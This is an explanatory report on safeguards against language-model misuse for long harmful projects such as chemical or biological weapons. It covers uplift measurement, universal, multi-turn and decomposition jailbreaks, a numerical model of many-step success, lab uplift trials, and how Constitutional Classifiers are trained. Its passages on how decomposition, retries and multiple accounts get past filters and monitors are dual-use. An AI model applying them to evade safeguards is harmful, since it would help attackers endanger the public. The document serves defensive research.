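# Defending AI models against harmful projects that need many interactions

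## How a long harmful process differs from a single harmful answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and then answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. The companies that offer these models to the public try to keep people from using them to do harm. A safeguard is any measure with that purpose, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its input and output, monitoring, banning accounts, or checking identities. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a method of writing prompts, that gets a forbidden answer out of the model despite the safeguards.

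The jailbreaks that people post as screenshots mostly produce one bad reply. A chatbot writes something racist or gives dangerous advice, and any harm the exchange can do is already in the text. Making an illegal drug or a chemical weapon at scale takes many stages. The maker has to acquire materials, often from suppliers who screen their customers, then produce the substance, purify it and scale up production. A weapon also has to survive storage and reach its target. An answer that covers one stage leaves a novice stuck at the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists roughly these stages as content that a filter should block.

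Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists, including people from the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit research organisation SecureBio, how much help a novice would need to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) summarises their view that the processes behind these weapons demand a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have one or more bottleneck steps. A model would add to the risk mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a rough estimate of dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. (AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's name for the set of protections it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025.) The estimate is expert judgement, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic keeps the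 detailed scenarios behind it secret. Anthropic also says that nobody has yet shown empirically that AI helps individuals build such weapons.

### What a novice needs from the model

The usual word for this kind of help is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful project that comes from using the model. It is a difference, so it depends on what the person could have done otherwise. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turn it into a number:

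$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of them that an attacker completes by exploiting a strong model with safeguards, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weaker model completes 45% of the tasks and the attacker completes 50% with the strong one, the uplift is only five percentage points, even if the individual answers look alarming.

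Other work measures uplift against different baselines. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares a world with the AI assistant to one without it, and Anthropic's safeguards report compares against the tools that attackers had in 2023. Under the first definition, the uplift from a given guarded model shrinks as freely available models improve and $r_{\text{weak}}$ rises, even though the public is no safer. With a baseline fixed in 2023, uplift does not shrink for this reason.

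For serious uplift to a non-expert, Sharma and colleagues think that three conditions must hold.

- **Reliability.** The novice must be able to get accurate information consistently, because a novice usually cannot tell a correct scientific claim from a wrong one.
- **Coverage.** The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions on which the novice needs guidance.
- **Detail.** The answers must be specific and correct, well beyond general knowledge.

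A single-query jailbreak is a prompt that gets one forbidden answer and need not work on any other question. That answer may well meet the condition on detail, but the jailbreak fails on coverage and does badly on reliability. An attacker who needs forty answers has to find forty jailbreaks, with no assurance that the next one will work or that its answer will be right.

A universal jailbreak removes that difficulty. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that "reliably bypasses LLM safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and leads the system to reveal highly detailed and specific harmful information. The attacker in effect has a model with no safeguards for that domain. Someone has to discover the method only once. It can then be reused with little effort, and people who could never have discovered it themselves can copy it from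 a forum.

"Universal" is a matter of degree, and sources use the word differently. Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) requires only that a technique consistently get past safety measures across multiple harmful queries. Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition, which requires an automatic procedure, or one trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. Anthropic's safeguards report describes "highly effective" universal jailbreaks as ones that carry over from one question to another and leave the model's competence intact. Some jailbreaks get an answer out of the model but make it worse, and Anthropic considers those unlikely to help a threat actor much.

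In a public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), only one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because the contestant had to supply parts of the final answer and rework the prompt for some other questions, and the remaining two did not qualify. Whether a jailbreak is universal doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only those eight answers, but it does matter in a real project, which keeps producing new questions.

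### Many questions, many turns, many harmless pieces

People often run together three properties of an attack, all of which involve "many" of something.

How universal a jailbreak is depends on how many questions it works on. In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with something innocent and gradually moves towards the forbidden request over several messages. Such an attack may work on only one question, and a universal jailbreak may fit in one message, though a method can be both universal and multi-turn.

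Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The attacker sends them separately, perhaps in unconnected conversations, and then combines the answers, sometimes with the help of a weaker model that has no safeguards. No single reply needs to contain anything forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to force a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or does not. An inferential adversary wants knowledge, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers, taken together, bring the correct conclusion closer. Even a model that resists every existing jailbreak could still give an inferential adversary that knowledge.

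Brown and colleagues measured how much this difference matters, using fifty harmful biology questions that strong models tend to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 got about 1% of them right when asked directly, and under 19% with the best of four jailbreaks, one of them multi-turn. Decomposition, which splits each question into harmless-looking sub-questions, raised the share of correct final answers to between 45% and 51%, with GPT-5 answering 48% of the sub-questions. Decomposition's advantage was specific to well-guarded models. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better. The test was also multiple-choice, so guessing earns some marks and nobody has to carry out a procedure. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of whether a novice would complete a real process.

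### What the defender gains from length, and what the defender loses

A project of dozens of requests gives the defender dozens of chances to notice it. If a monitor had an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each harmful request, it would miss all fifty requests in only about one of every two hundred fifty-request projects. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. A way of phrasing requests that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again, and a universal jailbreak is more or less defined by working repeatedly. A large number of requests therefore helps the defender more against an attacker who has to improvise than against one who already has a method that works.

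A company can also detect an attacker's search for the method. According to Anthropic's post on the contest, it can watch for users who repeatedly set off its filters, investigate them and repair whatever weakness they have found. The filters did not change during the contest, which made the attackers' task easier. Anthropic expects that it can often adjust a live product's filters within one to ten days, whereas the attacker's project takes weeks or months.

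The attacker also works half blind. Contestants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer contained enough detail to count. A criminal has nothing of the kind and can test an answer only by following it, with real materials, at the cost of money and time and some risk of injury or arrest. A safeguard that merely makes some answers wrong or vague can therefore do a good deal of damage to a long project, because the novice does not know which answers to distrust. (A later section, on a numerical model of many-step processes, works out how small failures accumulate.)

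However, the individual requests in a long process may look ordinary, which is a large disadvantage for defenders. Brown and colleagues describe a fraud in which people used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants often do. Brown and colleagues also cite the attacker who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, killing one person and injuring seven. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked how to build a bomb.

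*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a better filter cannot solve this by itself. If honest users send the same request as an attacker, nothing in the request distinguishes them. By contrast, Anthropic's safeguards report describes uplift through seemingly benign questions as unlikely because Anthropic's filters are designed to block such attempts.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a company can always block ambiguous requests for everybody. Anthropic's filters do seem to block many such requests. In tests before release, they blocked 65% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and leaves out the most dangerous details. Blocking this broadly raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. When Anthropic retrained a filter on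 new jailbreaks, that rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced but harmless biology questions. More generally, Glukhov and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any defence that guarantees a limit on what an inferential adversary can learn must also make the model less useful to honest people.

### The layers of defence

No single measure covers all of this, so developers combine several. Refusal training, which changes the model itself, stops people who simply ask, but it is weak on its own. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known for most models that relied on it. Developers also use classifiers, separate models that score text as harmful or harmless and can block a request when it arrives or an answer while it is being generated. Refusal training and classifiers mostly work on one exchange or one conversation. A stateful monitor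 judges a request in the light of earlier ones, so it has a chance of catching decomposition. Brown and colleagues propose a version that keeps a record for each user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to related requests from different accounts, since an attacker can open as many accounts as the provider allows. Identity checks at sign-up, suspensions and bans after repeated suspicious requests, and reports to the police in the worst cases make that harder. To learn where their defences fail, developers also pay outsiders for jailbreaks, search forums and black markets, and retrain the classifiers on what they find.

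If an attack gets past one layer of defence, another may stop it. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

### Harms that need only a few answers

All of this reasoning applies to long projects, but some harms require only brief help from a model. A person may lack only one fact, or need only an hour's help with a plan. The Las Vegas questions may have been of this kind, though it is hard to say what the answers added beyond an ordinary web search.

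Anthropic does not dispute the point. When it announced the new protections, it said they do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or withhold single facts that are commonly available. In its safeguards report, it accepts that protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. It also describes an intermediate case, in which a novice quickly gets a thorough plan from the model and then spends months carrying it out offline. Anthropic says it cannot be confident how likely this is. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would probably gain more by returning for advice as things go wrong. That seems plausible for a process that often fails in unforeseen ways, but much less plausible for one where the plan is the hard part.

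Clymer and colleagues find a similar limit in formal arguments that risk is low. Such a claim is difficult to justify, they find, when a few requests can cause significant harm or when the harm arrives faster than the developer can respond. They leave the fast cases as an open problem. The filters still run in these cases and may well block the one request that matters, but if they miss it, the defender has no second chance to prevent the harm.

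A harmful project that takes many requests today may take only a few later, because the number depends on how much a model can do with each request. A more capable model could reduce weeks of questions to a short session. Anthropic lists the length of access an attacker needs among the assumptions it has to keep checking.

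## A numerical model of safeguards on a process with many steps

When safeguards spoil a fair share of the answers in a long project, the damage multiplies from step to step. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues model this numerically for a process of $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing a step depends on the quality of the language model's answer about it. They measure that quality against a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer everything, which shows what an unguarded model would reveal.

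- With as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, the chance is 95%.
- With half that detail, it is 50%.
- With less, it is 5%.

Someone who uses the helpful-only model gets full detail every time. An attacker who faces safeguards gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time. Sharma and colleagues base these shares on the best performance by any one participant in a bounty programme, which a later section describes. The guarded attacker's average chance per step is then

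$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

Sharma and colleagues treat the steps as independent, so the chance of completing the whole process is $0.95^N$ without safeguards and $0.77^N$ with them.

| Steps | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

A safeguard that modestly lowers an attacker's chance of success on each step, from 95% to 77%, reduces the chance of completing a fifty-step process to about one in 470,000.

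### The average attacker and the typical one

Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about $10^5$ for fifty steps. The figure of 36,000 follows from the same assumptions but is smaller because it compares average success rates, and a few lucky attackers raise the average with safeguards.

Each time an attacker gets half the detail instead of all of it, the chance of finishing falls by a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A typical run of fifty steps has thirty full answers and twenty partial ones, so the chance falls by a factor of $1.9^{20}$, or about 380,000. Sharma and colleagues simulate the process by random sampling, and the median run in such a simulation is this typical one. Their figure of $10^5$ is the order of magnitude of the reduction in that run.

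Luck matters a great deal. About 3% of guarded attackers would get thirteen partial answers or fewer, and they would account for more than half of the expected successes. The median therefore describes the prospects of one ordinary attacker, while the average is a better guide for a company worried about thousands of possible attackers, any one of whom could do the harm. About 94% of runs would have between 14 and 26 partial answers, which corresponds to reductions from 8,000-fold to 18 million-fold. Sharma and colleagues warn that even this range understates the uncertainty, because it takes the assumptions as correct.

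The ratio is also a poor measure of how much harm the safeguards prevent. Of 1,000 people with an unrestricted model, about 77 would complete a fifty-step process, and the safeguards would stop practically all of them. About 600 would complete a ten-step process, and the safeguards would stop about 525 of them, although the reduction is only 8-fold. On these assumptions, safeguards stop the most people when the process has about eight steps. In a much longer process, most attackers would fail even without safeguards.

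### Second attempts

Sharma and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and list its simplifications. Real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, three fixed success rates stand in for a continuous range, and real adversaries may do better or worse than the participants in a bounty programme. They also note that a novice could probably recover from some errors by asking again. The effect of asking again turns out to be large. (The calculations that follow, on retries and on universal jailbreaks, are arithmetic on their assumptions and do not come from their paper.)

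Suppose the attacker can put each question to the model twice, the second result is independent of the first, and the attacker can tell which answer is better. The attacker is then left with half the detail only if both attempts fall short, which happens 16% of the time ($0.4^2$). Full detail rises from 60% to 84%, and the average chance per step becomes

$$0.84 \times 0.95 + 0.16 \times 0.50 = 0.878$$

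Over fifty steps, the reduction falls from 36,000-fold to about 50-fold. With a third attempt at each question, it is less than 5-fold.

This gain depends on the attacker recognising the better answer. An attacker who asks twice and picks at random still gets full detail only 60% of the time. A novice usually can't check whether a scientific claim is true, but may well notice that one answer gives quantities and conditions where another is vague. So the effect of asking again is probably between no gain and the full gain.

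The attacker can also find out whether an answer is correct by trying the step. Suppose a failed step is obvious at once, and the attacker may repeat it once with a new answer. The chance of success per step becomes $1 - 0.23^2$, or about 95%, with safeguards, and 99.75% without them. The chance of completing all fifty steps is then 6.6% with safeguards and 88% without them, a 13-fold reduction. An attacker who faces safeguards but can repeat each step once would thus do nearly as well as one who faces no safeguards but can't repeat any step.

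Repeating a step uses up materials and time, and some mistakes only show up several steps later, when the attacker has to redo everything in between. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much they delay the attacker, in a model discussed in a later section. Asking the AI model again also gives a monitor more requests to notice.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

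The multiplication is valid only if the attacker's success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. A universal jailbreak violates this condition. An attacker whose jailbreak gets full detail on every question has the same 7.7% chance of succeeding over fifty steps as someone who faces no safeguards.

The figure of 60% would be compatible with that situation. If 60% of attackers had a method that worked on every question and the other 40% got half the detail every time, 60% of answers would still give full detail. But attackers would complete a fifty-step process 4.6% of the time on average, so the safeguards would have reduced success only 1.7-fold rather than 36,000-fold.

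Even if few attackers have a universal jailbreak, they can largely determine the overall reduction. If one attacker in a hundred has one, the reduction cannot exceed 100-fold, even if the other ninety-nine always fail. To keep the reduction near 36,000-fold, the share of attackers with a universal jailbreak would have to be well below one in 36,000. The $10^5$ figure therefore applies only if practically nobody has a universal jailbreak, and the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely that is. The share could also rise overnight, since one person can find such a jailbreak and post it for everybody else.

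$N$ should count only the steps on which a novice needs the model. If an ordinary web search is enough for forty steps out of fifty, the safeguards affect ten, and the reduction is 8-fold. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the attacker always gets at least half the detail, which could instead make the estimated reduction too small. Each step on which safeguards held the attacker to the 5% chance would reduce success 19-fold compared with full detail. But retries and shared causes can remove nearly all of the effect, and I would not expect the remaining errors to cancel them exactly.

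### What happened in a laboratory

The success rates of 95%, 50% and 5% are assumptions about physical work. The largest test of how much a language model helps with such work is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

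The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The group with language models did better on other measures. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis they added afterwards, which pooled all five tasks, estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from some reduction in success to a substantial increase.

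These results cast the most doubt on the 5% chance of success that Sharma and colleagues assign to a step without useful help. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, a task with several steps. The 95% is harder to judge, since seven steps at 95% each would give about a 70% chance of completing the whole task, close to what the group with models achieved. But if people do nearly as well with a search engine, an unguarded model provides little uplift for safeguards to remove, however many steps the process has.

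The plans for the trial also show how correlation between steps can raise the chance of completing them all. Hong and colleagues expected the internet-only group to succeed at the three central tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. If the tasks were independent, 13% of the group would complete all three. But they assumed that people who are good at growing cells tend to be good at producing viruses too, which raised the expected completion rate to 18.8%. Ordinary differences in skill thus have a similar but milder effect to a universal jailbreak, because they concentrate successes in the same people.

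Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They attended 37 sessions on average, so each sent about 850 prompts, far more than the dozens of queries in Anthropic's rough estimate for a whole weapons project. Many were presumably follow-ups, so the number of prompts isn't the number of steps, but a monitor would still have had many prompts to examine.

### How far the trial can be trusted

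The trial's main limitation is the age of the models. Most participants' work relied on models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only during the trial. The trial was also too small to detect an effect reliably, given how few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were easier than their real counterparts, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

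Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, adds in a personal post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that such trials measure people's skill at using a model as well as the model's ability. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Righetti still considers the result very informative, partly because it surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasters surveyed before the results expected completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

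Researchers disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through hands-on practice. This fits the finding that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that wrong advice also played a large part. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choosing the pieces and method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

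Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that many had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% suggested by the original count. If the 41% rate had held for all 60 people who requested materials, correct advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. That assumption is generous because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

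Their finding supports the basic idea of the N-step model, because a bad early answer wasted the manual work that followed, and many novices did not notice in time. It also makes the trial a weaker guide to the present, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so they expect that new trials could find more uplift.

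### Later studies

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. The models by themselves often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Using that fourfold advantage as a success rate for physical steps in the N-step model would be a mistake. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratories. It also recommends measuring recovery from failure separately, which is the measurement that the calculations on retries most need.

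A search found no completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The later human studies it found concern written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had non-experts plan attacks with and without a language model. Specialists who did not know which group a plan came from then estimated, among other things, each stage's chance of success. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Its stage-by-stage scores are closer to the inputs of an N-step model than a single overall grade is, but they are still opinions about plans that nobody carried out.

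The AI company Reflection ran a smaller planning exercise before releasing its Beam model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Beam nor the rival model Kimi K3 materially helps novices. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample with one large outlier and no statistically significant result. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

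Even a clear laboratory result would not directly show how much the risk had changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Righetti's post for METR proposes running such trials about every six months, but the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

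## Filters trained from written rules (Constitutional Classifiers)

In the fifty-step calculation, safeguards help a great deal if they spoil a fair share of the answers and almost nobody has a universal jailbreak. Refusal training alone falls far short of that. In January 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a system meant to do better by putting two filters around a language model. One checks the user's input, the other checks the model's output, and either can block the exchange. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, which here means a written list of permitted and restricted content.

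Sharma and colleagues built two versions of the classifiers. Human red teamers attacked the first, a prototype that covered CBRN weapons in general and blocked about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The improved version covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it automatically. These results are from early 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the system with one that uses less compute and is harder to break.

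### What the constitution contains

The half of the chemical-weapons constitution that describes harmful content covers a project from start to finish. It restricts any conversation about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled substances. A separate entry covers evading checks by suppliers and export authorities.

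Because the list covers every stage of a project, the filters can interrupt the project at any stage. But these chances to stop it are not independent, because the same two classifiers judge every stage.

The harmless part is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as medicines, cooking, batteries and school laboratory work, and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also includes harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams and insider trading. The filter is trained to let these harmful requests through because it is meant to block only help with chemical weapons, and the guarded model's own refusal training still applies to everything else.

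The harmless entries on purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting into a college laboratory use some of the same words as the harmful entries. Presumably they keep the classifiers from flagging text just because it contains a word like "purification".

### Why harmless examples help to catch attacks

Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Removing one of the three groups of harmless entries at a time also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

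Harmless examples probably help the filter catch harmful requests because of how Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds, the scores above which the classifiers block. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false positives. For instance, the system could block at most 5% of single-question conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

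Suppose that harmless chemistry questions often score 0.8 out of 1. The threshold then has to be higher than 0.8, so an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If better training lowers the harmless questions' scores to 0.3, the threshold can drop to 0.5, and the filter catches the attack even though the attack still scores 0.7.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open prompt filter that takes this idea further. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and for every harmful subcategory the developers generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. In Astroware's own tests, the smaller of its two models wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public benchmarks. So people outside Anthropic can reproduce the method. But those benchmarks test general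 content moderation, so a good score is weak evidence that a filter would withstand someone who spends weeks looking for a universal jailbreak.

### From the list to training examples

A helpful-only model writes questions for every category in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model looks for refusals and removes them. Otherwise, the classifiers would be trained on harmless answers labeled as harmful.

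Language models then create more examples by paraphrasing the existing ones, translating them, changing the standing instructions that precede the conversation, recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. The classifiers therefore see the same forbidden request in many forms. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were trained on more kinds of transformation, trained on more data, or made larger. They also added harmless questions and answers, which they obtained from contractors rather than from customer conversations.

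Adding training data didn't always help. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent long attacks by outlining a whole conversation and then filling in each stage. Many of these attacks produced something harmful without answering the intended question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. They therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer, and balanced them with about as many innocent questions on the same topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and questions made up less than 2% of the training data. The improved version left out both, because the innocent examples were too close to the harmful categories and interfered with training.

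Using a written constitution lets Anthropic change the filter by editing the text and generating new training data, without anyone collecting and labeling examples by hand. People can also read the constitution to see what the filter is supposed to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Writing good rules is still slow, even if generating the data is quick. This rewrite took several weeks and drew on advice from outside experts.

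### One classifier for inputs and one for outputs

Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic has retrained for this one task. The improved version starts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it guards. Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from Haiku as it was before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. They suspect that assistant training gives a model a broader definition of harm (all talk of explosives, say), which conflicts with the narrower one in the constitution.

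The input classifier receives the user's text inside a template that explains the task and ends in an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. It gives its verdict by predicting how that sentence continues. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, regardless of what the hidden message contains. This rule covers a gap in the output classifier, which receives only the answer and so cannot judge text that makes no sense without the question.

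The output classifier in turn can catch attacks that the input classifier misses, because a well-disguised question still has to produce a useful answer. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each classifier by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming programme. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is surprisingly low, but even a helpful-only model gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters.

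### A score at every token

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a paper on filters for such streamed answers, explains that a filter that judges only complete answers leaves the service with two bad options. It can either show the text immediately, so that the user reads the harmful part before the filter acts, or hold the text back and make everybody wait. The output classifier avoids both problems by giving a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). The answer stops as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

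Sharma and colleagues produced these scores by adding a value head to the classifier. This small extra layer turns the classifier's internal state at each token into a number $z$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The unfinished-sentence format was somewhat more accurate for outputs too, but they chose the value head because it made streaming simpler to implement.

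Each score is a prediction about the whole answer, including the part that the model has not written yet. Let the answer consist of tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The score after the first $T'$ tokens is $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$. Training adjusts the classifier to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

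- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong score. It equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is near zero for a confident correct score and very large for a confident wrong one. The sum adds up this penalty over all positions in the answer.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the penalty for predicting the next token of the text badly, which is the ordinary training objective of a language model. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from what it already knows about language.
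- $\lambda$ is a number that sets how much this second penalty counts.

The obvious choice for the score at position $T'$ is the value head's current output, $\sigma(z_{T'})$. In use, however, the system can't take back a block. If the score crosses the threshold at token 40, the user never sees token 41, however innocent the rest would have been. The highest score so far therefore matters more than the current one, and Sharma and colleagues wanted the training to reflect that. They used the running maximum:

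$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Two invented answers of four tokens each show the difference.

| Answer | Scores at each token | Penalty with direct scores | Penalty with running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Harmful | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

With direct scores, the false alarm at the second token of the harmless answer counts once. With the running maximum, it counts at every position from there on, which is 499 times in a 500-token answer. In the harmful answer, the classifier correctly raises the alarm at the second token. The low scores after that are penalised with direct scores but not with the running maximum, since the user would never have seen that text.

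The running maximum has a drawback early in training. Only the token with the highest score so far gets corrected, which can make the learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so training begins with direct scores. It rises steadily to 1 by three quarters of the way through training, and after that only the running maximum counts.

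### Where in an answer the harm begins

The classifier scores the beginnings of answers, but it is trained on labels for whole answers. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and then only one becomes harmful. An ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the harmless opening, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor system. They treat this as a fault and change the loss for the newer classifiers.

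*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an answer are. In the paper's tests, it intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable filter trained to recognize where harm begins. Stopping early is useful when the next sentence might contain the crucial detail of a weapon, but some honest users will lose an answer that only began like a harmful one.

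Another option is to label individual tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) labels everything before the first harmful passage as safe, and that passage and everything after it as unsafe. In its first set of training data, only 2.2% of the unsafe answers had any safe text before the harm. A filter given both the question and the answer can do well on such data by classifying the question alone, and this filter largely did so. When the same question had one safe and one unsafe answer, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. After a second round of training on examples designed to correct this, the filter's average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100.

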